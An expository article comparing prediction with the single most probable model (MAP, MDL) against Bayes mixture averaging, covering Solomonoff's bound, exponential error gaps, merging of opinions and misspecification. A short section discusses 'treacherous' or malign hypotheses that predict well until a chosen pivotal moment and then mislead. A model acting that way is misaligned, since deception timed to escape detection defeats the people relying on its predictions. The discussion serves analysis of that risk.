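# Acting on the single best model or on the full posterior: errors, manipulation and safety

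## What it means to act on one model or on the whole posterior

In Bayesian statistics and machine learning, a learner usually has several candidate explanations of the same data. It gives each one a probability, revises the probabilities as observations come in, and then uses them to make a prediction or choose an action. It can act as if the most probable explanation were true, or it can average the predictions of all the explanations, weighting each by its probability. The two methods often agree once there is enough data. Until then, they can differ considerably in the size of their errors and in how much one bad explanation can affect the result.

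The disagreement is old. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace one side of it to Epicurus, who held that if several theories fit the observations we should keep them all. One of his followers gave the example of a dead body lying far away: poison, disease and attack all stay on the list of causes until someone goes and looks. The other side is Ockham's razor, which on their reading tells us to discard everything except the simplest theory that fits. Averaging is roughly Epicurus with numbers attached, and picking one model is roughly Ockham. (Only roughly, because an average can favour simple theories too, through the probabilities it starts from.)

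### Hypotheses, weights and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis, or model, is a candidate description of the world that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations. Write h(x) for the probability that hypothesis h gives to the sequence x. Its prediction for the next observation a, once x has happened, follows by division:

h(a | x) = h(xa) / h(x)

Here xa means x followed by a. For a fair coin, the prediction is one half whatever x was. For a deck of cards in a known order, the prediction puts all its probability on a single card, which x determines. The definition allows the pattern to change over time, so a coin that is fair for a thousand tosses and then always lands heads is also a valid hypothesis.

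Before any data arrive, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight w(h), and these weights add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior weight after the data x:

w(h | x) = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = Σ w(g) · g(x), summed over all hypotheses g

A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the data a higher probability than the hypotheses did on average, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every hypothesis, so the ratio between two posterior weights depends only on the two priors and the two probabilities given to the data. If two hypotheses gave the data the same probability, their weights stay in the same ratio as their priors, however much data there is.

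The denominator ξ is itself a probability distribution over sequences, and it is the Bayes mixture. Its prediction ξ(xa)/ξ(x) works out to

ξ(a | x) = Σ w(h | x) · h(a | x)

which is the average of all the predictions, each counted by its posterior weight. The MAP model (for "maximum a posteriori") is the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, and a learner that uses it predicts h(a | x) for that h alone. Posterior sampling is a third option: the learner draws one hypothesis at random, with chances equal to the posterior weights, and acts on it for a while.

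Suppose three hypotheses about the weather have posterior weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and they put the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The first has the most weight, so it is the MAP model and the MAP forecast is 0.9. The other two hypotheses give a much lower probability, and together they hold 60 per cent of the posterior weight. The mixture averages all three forecasts by weight, which gives 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.48, a probability that none of the hypotheses assigns.

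Suppose the day turns out dry. The probability of this was 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the other two, so Bayes' rule moves the weights to about 0.08, 0.54 and 0.38. If each hypothesis has the same forecast for the next day, the MAP forecast drops from 0.9 to 0.2, because the second hypothesis now has the largest weight, while the mixture forecast drops from 0.48 to 0.25.

The MAP model also depends on how the learner divides up the possibilities. If the second and third hypotheses were the same hypothesis written in two ways, merging them would give it a weight of 0.60 and change the MAP forecast to 0.2. The mixture would still forecast 0.48. Neural networks do have such duplicates. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, point out that swapping two hidden units in the same layer changes the parameters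 but not the network's behaviour.

### The shortest description and the most probable model

Data compression also leads to the MAP model. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. In the original version, the description has two parts, one for the model and one for the data given the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice first sends the model h, using L(h) bits, and then sends the data x in a code built from that model, using −log₂ h(x) bits. She chooses the h that makes the total smallest.

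A theorem called Kraft's inequality connects these code lengths to probabilities. For any probability distribution there is a code that spends −log₂ p bits on an item of probability p, give or take rounding, and every code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. So let the code length of a model be minus the log of its prior weight, L(h) = −log₂ w(h). The total becomes

−log₂ w(h) − log₂ h(x) = −log₂ [w(h) · h(x)]

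Because the logarithm is increasing, the hypothesis with the shortest total has the largest product w(h) · h(x), so it is the MAP model. For example, a model with prior weight 1/8 that gives the data a probability of 1/1024 has a total of 3 + 10 = 13 bits. A more complicated model with prior weight 1/64 that gives the data a probability of 1/32 has a total of 6 + 5 = 11 bits. The second total is two bits shorter, so that model's posterior weight is four times as large.

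The equivalence holds for two-part MDL, which the field has since moved on from. A two-part code wastes codewords on data that Bob can rule out once he knows which model Alice picked, because that data would have led her to pick another. The mixture gives a code that is never longer than the two-part code, since ξ(x) is a sum that includes the winning product w(h) · h(x). A two-part code also has to round continuous parameters to some precision, and Yang and colleagues note that for neural networks the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts.

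*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes modern MDL, which assigns one universal distribution to each model. A "model" here is a whole family of distributions, such as all possible biases of a coin. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that a universal code compresses every sequence almost as well as whichever code in the set does best on that sequence. The two-part code is the oldest example, and a Bayes mixture over the family is another. A third, the normalized maximum likelihood distribution, gives each possible data set a probability proportional to the one that its best-fitting family member would give. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that this distribution has the smallest worst-case excess code length over the best fit in hindsight. A fourth, the prequential code, predicts each observation from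 parameters fitted to the earlier ones, so the sender never transmits any parameters.

Modern MDL also loosens the prior. Grünwald and Roos replace it with a "luckiness function", which need not sum to one and expresses where the learner hopes to do well on little data, rather than what it believes. When the luckiness function is a probability density, the resulting estimate is the MAP model. Methods called MDL therefore differ in whether they commit to one hypothesis. Two-part MDL does, while MDL prediction with a Bayesian universal distribution uses an average that is generally not a member of the family.

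### Fixing the model first, or choosing it again for each continuation

Even within two-part MDL, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) distinguishes static from dynamic prediction. Static MDL finds the best model for the data so far and predicts with it. Dynamic MDL finds the best model for the data extended by each possible next observation, then compares the scores.

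In the rain example, static MDL gives the MAP forecast of 0.9. Dynamic MDL scores rain at 0.36, the largest of 0.40 × 0.9, 0.35 × 0.2 and 0.25 × 0.2. It scores a dry day at 0.28, the largest of 0.40 × 0.1, 0.35 × 0.8 and 0.25 × 0.8. Dividing these scores by the leading model's current weight of 0.40 gives 0.9 and 0.7. These add up to more than one, so the learner rescales them and gets a rain probability of 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56.

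| Rule | Probability of rain |
|---|---|
| MAP model (static MDL) | 0.90 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 0.56 |
| Bayes mixture | 0.48 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.90 with chance 0.40, or 0.20 with chance 0.60 |

Dynamic MDL predicts almost what the mixture does because it uses the second hypothesis to account for the dry day, even though the first one leads. In their work on regression, Poland and Hutter say this takes almost as much computation as the full mixture. People mostly use static MDL. According to Poland and Hutter, training a neural network with a complexity penalty to prevent overfitting amounts to searching for the static MDL model within a certain class. Only that one network then makes the predictions. They acknowledge that this doesn't apply to some penalties, which are based on a different theory.

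Posterior sampling also commits to one hypothesis, but only temporarily. The method dates from the 1930s and is also called Thompson sampling or probability matching (*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, 2013). Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state it for very general environments: draw a hypothesis from the posterior, follow the plan that is best if it is true for one "effective horizon", then draw again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction of the weight the agent puts on future reward. If each step counts 1% less than the one before and the fraction is 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps. The length matters because an agent that redraws at every step may abandon a long plan before it yields its reward. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) uses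 simulations to compare redrawing every step with redrawing every episode, and the advantage of redrawing every episode can grow without limit.

### Solomonoff's prior

All of these rules need prior weights. The best-known general way to assign them is Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal to consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express and weight each by its simplicity. In the usual version, w(h) = 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes h on some fixed universal computer, so each extra bit halves the weight. A nearly equivalent method is to feed the computer coin flips and find the probability that its output begins with the data seen so far. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as reconciling Epicurus with Ockham, since every computable hypothesis keeps some weight and the simple ones get most of it. Solomonoff induction, which is prediction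 with this prior, is a Bayes mixture. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it as a posterior-weighted average over all hypotheses. (That essay uses a variant prior, in which a hypothesis also gains weight if many different programs produce it.) No computer can calculate the prior exactly, and the weights depend somewhat on the choice of universal computer. The prior serves mainly as an ideal, and it is contested, since *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that it gives influence to hypotheses containing agents with their own goals.

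### Ordinary error and timed error

How well any of these rules performs depends first on whether the hypotheses include the process that generates the data. The problem is realizable if they do and misspecified if they don't. Solomonoff's class makes the problem realizable whenever the world is computable, but almost no class that people use in practice is that broad. Poland and Hutter stress that guarantees for both MDL and the mixture need realizability in general, although a hypothesis close enough to the truth can be sufficient.

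An adversarial hypothesis, also called "malign" or "treacherous", predicts well until a chosen moment and then makes false predictions that serve some other end. Such hypotheses can occur in both realizable and misspecified cases.

Bayes' rule handles ordinary error well. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.5 every day, and a hypothesis puts it at 0.2. After thirty days, fifteen of them wet, that hypothesis has lost weight relative to the truth by a factor of about 800. A second hypothesis assigns 0.5 on each of those thirty days, but 0.01 on the thirty-first, the day of an outdoor wedding. It has lost no weight relative to the truth by the morning of the wedding, because the two have made identical predictions so far. If it rains that day, the second hypothesis loses weight by a factor of 50, but only after the wedding has been rained on.

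Unintended errors can also appear late, as when a weather model that leaves out the monsoon does well for months. In the adversarial case, the error falls where it benefits someone most, so good average accuracy is little reassurance. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses such an adversary, which might intervene after any "pivotal moment", and notes that a complete version of the hypothesis has to specify which moment.

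Exposing one such hypothesis as wrong also doesn't solve the problem if there are many of them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case in which many models of similar weight almost agree with the true one, but one differs from it at the first step, another at the second, and so on. The data then exclude the models one at a time, so the weight on the true model rises slowly. If half the models had confidently predicted one thing and half another, that weight would have nearly doubled in a single step.

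### Why commit, and why average

The simplest reason to commit to one model is that it takes less computation. A mixture has to keep and run every hypothesis, and Poland and Hutter observe that in many cases it is hard even to approximate. A single model is also easier to study. Someone can read it, test it on unusual inputs and work out what it will do next year, whereas the mixture's forecast of 0.48 does not come from any single mechanism they could examine. People also often want the explanation for its own sake, as in science, where a good model is a large part of the goal.

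The case for averaging, as Rathmanner and Hutter put it, is that an agent needs accurate predictions to make decisions, and it can get them without identifying the true hypothesis. In the realizable case, the mixture also has much better error guarantees than the single best model.

Averaging matters most when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient with a 10 per cent chance of cancer, where missing a cancer carries a loss of 1 and treating a healthy patient a loss of 0.01. Treatment has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, against 0.1 for doing nothing, so the doctor should treat. Suppose the 10 per cent is the posterior weight of a hypothesis on which the patient certainly has cancer, and the remaining 90 per cent belongs to one on which the patient certainly does not. A doctor who acts on the mixture should still treat. A doctor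 who acts on the MAP model would not, however large the loss from a missed cancer, because that model puts the chance of cancer at zero.

An adversarial hypothesis with a tenth of the weight can change the mixture's recommendation in the same way, by predicting a large enough loss from every action except one. Under the MAP rule, it has no effect unless it has the most weight, in which case it alone determines the action.

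## Prediction errors when the true model is among the candidates

Suppose the problem is realizable, meaning that the process generating the data is one of the hypotheses, and that this hypothesis has prior weight w. A learner will eventually predict well using either the Bayes mixture or the single best model, but the two rules differ in how much total error it can make. The total is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture, while the general guarantee for the single best model is of order 1/w, which is exponentially larger. If the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, w is 2^(−20), and the bound is about 14 for the mixture and on the order of a million for the single best model.

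### Solomonoff's bound for the mixture

Write μ for the true process, x for the data so far and a for a possible next observation. The mixture's squared error at one step is the sum of (μ(a | x) − ξ(a | x))² over all a. It is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities, and two when the forecast and the truth each put all their probability on different outcomes. Now take the expected value E over the data that μ might generate, and add up over all steps t, without end. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this sum is finite for his prior. Poland and Hutter state the result for any countable class, meaning one whose members form a finite or infinite list:

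Σ_t E Σ_a (μ(a | x) − ξ(a | x))² ≤ ln(1/w)

The proof is easiest when the truth is deterministic, that is, one fixed sequence. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, handles this case in a couple of lines. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the mixture gives to the observations that actually occur. Their product is ξ(x), the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. The true hypothesis gives that sequence probability one, so it contributes w to ξ(x), which can therefore never fall below w. Taking logs gives

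−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ ≤ ln(1/w)

and the squared error at each step is no more than that step's −ln p.

When the true model is deterministic, the mixture's total log loss is at most ln(1/w). Each time the mixture gives probability one half to what happens next, it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to that total. For a true model of 20 bits, w = 2⁻²⁰ and the limit is about 13.9, which allows at most 20 such steps.

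When the truth is random, the same argument works with KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum that includes w · μ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every x, and ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w). This log ratio for a whole sequence is the sum of the log ratios for its steps, so its expected value is the expected total of the KL divergences at each step. Squared error is never more than KL divergence, so the expected total squared error is also at most ln(1/w). Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, points out that the proof uses no property of the mixture except ξ ≥ w · μ.

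A finite total means that large errors are rare. In Poland and Hutter's version of the argument, the expected number of steps at which the mixture is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For 20 bits and an ε of 0.1, that is about 1,400 steps. These steps could all come in the first hour or be spread over a century, because the bound doesn't limit when they occur. Bad luck is unlikely to add much to the total. According to Hutter, if errors are measured by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, the chance that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by 10 or more is under one per cent.

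Good forecasts also lead to good decisions. Suppose each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1, depending on what happens next. Hutter shows that the square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the expected loss of someone who knows the truth by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), or 5.3 for a truth of 20 bits. If the informed loss is 100, the mixture's is at most about 233, and if it is 10,000, the mixture's is at most about 11,100. The bound on the mixture's relative disadvantage therefore shrinks as the informed loss grows.

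### Why the single best model can make exponentially more errors

If the truth is deterministic and every hypothesis predicts one definite sequence, the MAP model is the heaviest hypothesis that the data have not yet refuted. When it predicts wrongly, the learner discards it for good and moves to the next heaviest. The weights add up to one, so at most 1/w hypotheses, including the truth, can weigh as much as the truth does. The learner may have to discard all the others first, making one mistake with each, for up to 1/w − 1 mistakes. If the truth has a weight of 2^-20 (20 bits), the limit is 1,048,575 mistakes.

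A learner can instead predict each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones by choosing whichever has more weight in the mixture. Each mistake eliminates the hypotheses that predicted the wrong symbol, which held at least half of the surviving weight. That weight starts at one and can't fall below w, the prior weight of the true model, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, or 20. When a learner predicts with the MAP model alone, a mistake may eliminate only that model.

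Poland and Hutter prove that similar bounds also hold when the hypotheses are probabilistic, both for static MDL and for dynamic MDL, which chooses the best model again for each possible continuation.

| Rule | Bound on total expected squared error | For a truth of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | ln(1/w) | 14 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 2/w | 2.1 million |
| Dynamic MDL, not rescaled | 8/w | 8.4 million |
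| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |
| Static MDL, rescaled | 32/w | 34 million |

The rescaled dynamic bound is 1/w + ln(1/w), or about 1.05 million. Rescaling static MDL matters only if some hypotheses assign probabilities to the possible outcomes that add up to less than one, as happens with programs that may stop producing output. Poland and Hutter found the same exponential gap in their work on regression and classification.

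The proof for dynamic MDL starts like Solomonoff's. The score of the best model, ρ(x), is the largest value of w(h) · h(x) over all hypotheses h. The true hypothesis μ is one of these hypotheses, so ρ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), just as for the mixture. If the ratios ρ(xa)/ρ(x) were proper probabilities, the rest of the proof would also hold, and MDL would have the same bound, ln(1/w).

But they aren't. In the rain example of the previous section, the two ratios were 0.9 and 0.7, and the learner had to divide by their sum, 1.6. Dividing by a sum s adds ln s to the log loss at that step, and ln s is at most s − 1. So the expected extra loss at one step is at most

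Σ_x μ(x) · [Σ_a ρ(xa) − ρ(x)] / ρ(x)

where x runs over all data sequences of the length reached so far. Since μ(x)/ρ(x) is at most 1/w, we can replace it by 1/w and take it outside the sum. What is left is the total of ρ over all sequences one step longer, minus the total of ρ over the present ones. Adding up over all steps, each total cancels against the next, and the remainder is at most one because ρ never exceeds ξ. The extra loss therefore comes to at most 1/w. In Solomonoff's argument, the ratio 1/w appears inside a logarithm. Here it is a plain factor, and that is where the exponential comes from.

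The bracket in the formula is zero unless some possible next observation would make a different model the best. All of the learner's extra error therefore comes from changes in which model is best, and these do not affect the mixture because it does not select a single model. Static MDL has a larger constant because of two further comparisons, one between the rescaled and raw dynamic forecasts and one between the dynamic and static forecasts.

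Squared error understates how badly static MDL can predict. Poland and Hutter give an example with two coins of equal weight, one fair and one that never lands heads. The fair coin is the true one. If the first toss is tails, which happens half the time, the MAP model is the coin that never lands heads. It gives heads a probability of zero, so the expected log loss on the next toss is infinite. The mixture's total extra log loss over all time is at most ln 2.

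### A class on which the bound is nearly exact

These are upper bounds, and the true errors could be much smaller. Poland and Hutter therefore construct a class of N deterministic hypotheses, each with weight 1/N, on which dynamic MDL does about as badly as the bound allows. The true sequence is all ones. For each k from 1 to N − 1, one of the other hypotheses predicts ones before step k and zeros from step k onward.

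At each step t up to N − 1, the data so far are all 1s. One surviving hypothesis predicts 0s from step t on, while the true hypothesis, and possibly others, predict another 1. The best model for a 0 and the best model for a 1 both score 1/N, so dynamic MDL gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. The squared error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 at every step until all the false hypotheses are eliminated, for a total of (N − 1)/2.

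The mixture counts how many hypotheses are on each side. If k of them survive, one predicts a zero and k − 1 predict a one, so the mixture gives the zero a probability of 1/k. The squared error is 2/k². As k falls from N to 2, the total is

2 · (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/N²)

which is less than 2 · (π²/6 − 1), or about 1.29, however large N is. With a thousand hypotheses, dynamic MDL has a total error of 499.5. With 2^20 of them, so that the truth has 20 bits, it has a total error of about 524,000, and the mixture's is still below 1.3.

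The errors of static MDL here depend on how the learner breaks ties. If ties always go to the true model, it makes no errors. But if the false hypotheses have very slightly more weight than the true one, and those that switch sooner have more weight than those that switch later, then the MAP model at each step is the one that predicts a zero at that step. The squared error is 2 each time, for a total of 2(N − 1), and the learner's confidence in the next switch stays the same even after a thousand wrong predictions.

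The mixture's errors come mostly at the end. When only the truth and one rival are left, the mixture also gives them even odds, and that step accounts for 0.5 of its total error of 1.29. Averaging works well in this example because the rivals switch at different times, so the other models outweigh each rival when it switches. Averaging gives much less protection against a single rival with a large weight, or many rivals that switch at the same moment.

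### Coins, and when slow convergence is tolerable

Poland and Hutter show that the exponentially large error also occurs with ordinary coins, not just with such contrived sequences. The true coin is fair, and there are N others with probabilities of heads of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from fair as the one before. All have the same weight. The total expected squared error of static MDL is then at least (N − 4)/84. If the true coin takes 20 bits to describe, the error is at least about 12,500, compared with at most 14 for the mixture.

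The total grows roughly in proportion to N because each of the N coins contributes about the same amount. Halving a coin's bias divides the squared error by four, but the error then persists for about four times as many tosses, because the coin is harder to tell from a fair one.

Poland and Hutter nevertheless call this case tolerable, because the error at toss n falls roughly like 1/n for an extremely long time. Each term soon becomes negligible, even though the sum can become very large. In the example with the switching sequences, by contrast, the error stays at one half for about 1/w steps, which they consider critical. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) shows that the expected squared error after n tosses is of order K/n, where K is the description length of the truth in bits. The error therefore depends on K, which is 20 here, rather than on 2^K,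 which is about a million. After 10,000 tosses it is of the order of 0.002, and almost all of the total of 12,500 comes from tosses too far in the future for anyone to observe. At least for coins, the error at a given time should matter more than the infinite total to someone who has to act on the forecasts.

MDL generally works well when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, such as coin tosses. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1991 that with such data and a countable class, MDL eventually selects the true model and keeps it. This follows from the law of large numbers, because each observation increases the true model's lead over a wrong model by, on average, the KL divergence between them. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a wrong model puts the probability at 0.2. The true model gains an average of 0.32 bits a day, so even if it takes 20 bits more to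 describe, it will be ahead after about 62 days on average. Barron and Cover also showed that the expected excess code length per observation shrinks like K/n.

The total error can also be small if the weights have the right structure. Poland and Hutter prove that for coins it is of order K when any false parameter very close to the true one has a long description. Binary fractions such as 0.1011 meet this condition if each one's description has at least as many bits as the fraction has digits, because a fraction that agrees with the true parameter to many places needs many digits. Their simulations with such a code gave totals of no more than K/2. The bad class breaks the condition because it includes coins ever closer to the fair one without giving them longer descriptions. Doubling the weight of the true coin would hardly help, since the large error comes from how the false coins are arranged.

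For a finite class of N coins, the total is similarly at most of order N + K. This improves on 1/w if the truth has a much smaller weight than 1/N, as it may when someone tests a few hypotheses and the true one had seemed very unlikely. The question is open for Solomonoff's prior restricted to coins with computable biases. Poland and Hutter also note that some universal computers give the closely packed coins equally short programs, so the choice of computer matters more for MDL than the usual "up to a constant" suggests. None of these conditions helps with the switching sequences, which are not independent draws.

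Milovanov penalizes complexity more heavily by counting the model's program length K(h) three times in the two-part total instead of once. The proven bound on the total expected squared error is still exponential, of order K · 2^(1.5K) for a true model of K bits. It comes from multiplying the error that one model can cause while it is selected by the number of models that might ever be selected. Milovanov knows of no case in which exponentially many models are actually selected, so the bound may be far too pessimistic.

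In exchange, this rule has a guarantee that some mixtures lack. Solomonoff's theorem implies that the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth with probability one, but the exceptions can include Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every effective test of randomness. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed a universal mixture that fails to converge on one of these sequences, while Milovanov's single best explanation converges on all of them. This advantage of choosing one model is real but fairly academic, because the sequences on which the mixture fails have total probability zero.

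### Predicting the whole future

The bounds so far cover only the next observation, and small errors at each step can add up over a long future. Suppose one model gives a machine a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down each day, and another gives it no chance. Their forecasts for tomorrow differ by only 0.001, but the first model gives probability one to the machine eventually breaking down, while the second gives probability zero. Total variation distance captures this because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, including events in the unlimited future.

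David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Bayesian prediction succeeds even by this measure. If a distribution P generates the data, and a distribution Q gives positive probability to every event that P does, then with probability one the total variation distance between their predictions goes to zero. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions, because P and Q can represent the beliefs of two people who assign different probabilities to events but agree on which events are possible. The Bayes mixture ξ meets the condition because it is at least w · μ, so it merges with the true distribution μ.

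*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves the same for MDL. The only conditions are that the class is countable and contains the true model, so the data need not be independent and their statistics may change over time. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem does not apply directly, because the MAP model changes as data arrive and the sequence of chosen models isn't a single distribution Q.

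Hutter's proof uses the ratio h(x)/μ(x) for each hypothesis h, where μ is the true distribution. With probability one, this ratio converges as the data grow. If the limit is zero, MDL eventually stops choosing h. If the limit is positive, a refinement of Blackwell and Dubins' theorem shows that h's predictions merge with those of μ on that sequence. For a finite class, it follows that MDL's predictions also merge with those of μ.

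In an infinite class, new and more complex hypotheses might keep taking the lead for a while. To rule this out, Hutter combines all hypotheses beyond a certain point in the list into one mixture, with total prior weight δ. The probability that any of them leads infinitely often is then at most δ/w, where w is the prior weight of the truth. For a truth of 20 bits, this bound is below one per cent once δ is below about 10^(−8), and starting the mixture further down the list makes it as small as one likes. Hutter remarks that this step in a sense reduces MDL to Bayes.

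The theorem doesn't imply that MDL finds the true model. Poland and Hutter construct a pair of hypotheses whose forecasts converge. With probability at least 3/4, MDL switches between the two forever, so it never settles on which one is correct.

### No date for the refutation

Convergence in the limit can also take arbitrarily long. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses. The simpler one predicts ones for ever, and the true one predicts n ones followed by zeros for ever. MDL selects the simpler hypothesis and predicts perfectly for n steps, then makes one mistake and switches to the true one.

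This is an excellent record for one-step predictions. But at all n steps, the chosen model was completely wrong about the long run, with a total variation distance of one from the truth, and the theorem does not limit n. Predicting a fixed number of steps ahead, h, is an intermediate case. Each wrong model can then cause up to h wrong forecasts before the outcome of the first is observed, so there are at most h · (m − 1) errors if the truth is the m-th simplest hypothesis. With an unlimited horizon, the number of errors is finite, but no formula in m bounds it.

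The mixture's errors can also come arbitrarily late. Suppose the simpler hypothesis has a weight of 0.8 and the true one 0.2. Both predict ones for the first n steps, so their weights don't change, and the mixture's total variation distance from the truth stays at 0.8 until the first zero. Unlike MDL, however, the mixture gives a 20 per cent chance throughout that zeros will begin at step n + 1, so a learner using it can prepare for that event if the stakes are high enough. When the zero arrives, the mixture's log loss is ln 5, or about 1.6, which is the most its bound allows in total. The log loss under MDL is infinite, because the learner gave that zero no chance.

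### Infinite-dimensional classes and the choice of prior

These results require the true model to have positive prior weight. If a coin's bias can be any real number between 0 and 1 and the prior is spread smoothly over that range, each particular bias has weight zero and ln(1/w) is infinite. Large errors are still rare for families with a fixed number d of parameters because, under mild conditions, the mixture's total KL divergence over n observations grows only like (d/2) ln n, as Hutter explains in the 2007 paper.

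Bayesian learning can fail when there are infinitely many parameters. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, call a prior consistent if the posterior concentrates around the true parameters as data accumulate, whatever the true parameters are. Any prior that doesn't exclude the truth is consistent for a die with finitely many sides, but Freedman found a counterexample in 1963 for a die with infinitely many sides. The prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior became more and more certain of a particular wrong distribution.

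Their 1986 example is closer to statistical practice. A statistician measures a quantity repeatedly, with errors that are symmetric around zero but have an unknown distribution. She puts a normal prior on the quantity and a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, on the error distribution. The Dirichlet prior is centred on the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. For a certain true error distribution with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate does not converge to the true value. With a large sample, it is too high by roughly a fixed amount about half the time and too low by the same amount the other half. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to the true value.

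The estimate goes wrong because it is calculated as if the errors were Cauchy. Suppose the measurements fall in two equal bunches, 2 above the true value and 2 below it. The Cauchy likelihood then has two equal peaks, about 1.7 above and below the true value, rather than one in the middle. Small chance imbalances in the data determine which peak is higher, and so which one becomes the estimate. More data make the peaks sharper but don't move them closer to the middle.

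Adding a hypothesis can also make a consistent prior inconsistent. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that this may happen to priors on distributions over the integers when one particular distribution gets a positive weight of its own. Giving it that weight is natural when testing whether it is the true distribution.

Peter Grünwald argues that MDL is immune to this. In a 2007 blog post, *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*, he points out that modern MDL has to use a universal code. Two theorems by Barron show that estimates based on such codes must be consistent. The priors in Diaconis and Freedman's examples do not give universal codes, because the model contains distributions whose data they fail to compress, however much data there are. So MDL rules those priors out, while Bayesian theory permits them. Grünwald adds that the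 same test can also give a reason to choose a prior. In Gaussian process regression, a common method for fitting smooth functions, one standard prior has a coding overhead that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, whereas for many others it grows as a power of that amount.

One Bayesian answer to the original examples was that nobody would use such a prior. This was fair for the 1963 construction, which Freedman had designed to fail, but Diaconis and Freedman reply that the later examples use priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. Another answer relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1948. Under any given prior, the parameters for which the posterior goes wrong have total probability zero, so a person who really holds that prior is certain that the posterior will converge. Diaconis and Freedman accept this, and call inconsistency on such a set an "irrelevant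 nuisance" for someone with a sharply defined prior.

Diaconis and Freedman object that hardly anyone has such a prior in a problem with many parameters. People have rough opinions and pick a mathematically convenient prior. With few parameters, the data soon correct the arbitrary details, but with very many, they warn, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". As a check that a Bayesian can accept, they suggest inventing some data before using a prior, computing the posterior and seeing whether one would believe it. They also prove that, under some regularity conditions, a prior is consistent exactly when someone with any other prior would be sure of coming to agree with its holder about future data.

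Doob's answer is correct, but it only helps a person who takes the prior literally. Grünwald's test is more useful for everyone else, since it can reject a bad prior before any data arrive. The test doesn't favour acting on a single model, because a Bayes mixture with a suitable prior is itself a universal code, so a learner can pass the test and still average. In a countable class that contains the truth, Blackwell and Dubins' theorem guarantees that the mixture converges, and the mixture keeps its exponentially smaller error bound. Grünwald also says that both methods can fail when the class contains only a good approximation to the truth.

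## Prediction errors when every candidate model is wrong

Suppose a learner watches someone toss a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The two are equally wrong and start with equal weight, so the Bayes mixture's first forecast is 0.5, which is correct. More data then make the mixture worse. Each head raises the log of the posterior odds on the 0.6 hypothesis by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and each tail lowers it by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which puts the log odds about 40 above or below zero and gives one of the two wrong hypotheses, at random, odds of more than 10^17 to one.

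After 10,000 tosses, there is a 91 per cent chance that one hypothesis has more than 99 per cent of the weight. The mixture has then in effect become a single overconfident model. A second learner who saw a different 10,000 tosses of the same coin would have an even chance of ending up certain of the other hypothesis.

Averaging barely helps here. Over the 10,000 tosses, a learner using the MAP model has an expected log loss 204 higher than someone who always forecasts 0.5. For the mixture, the extra loss is about 189. The mixture does slightly better because its forecast moves back towards 0.5 whenever heads and tails are nearly level, but this reduces the extra loss by only 8 per cent.

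Biologists use molecular sequences to work out how species are related, and Bayesian methods have long given suspiciously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) show that when the models under comparison are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to support one with high confidence and reject the others. A very high posterior probability for one tree may therefore come from chance features of a long sequence.

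### When the posterior finds the closest model

Exact ties are rare, and a small difference between the hypotheses is eventually decisive. If the true probability of heads is 0.51, the 0.6 coin gains an average of about 0.008 in log odds per toss. After 10,000 tosses its expected lead is 81, about twice the typical random fluctuation, so it is ahead about 98 per cent of the time.

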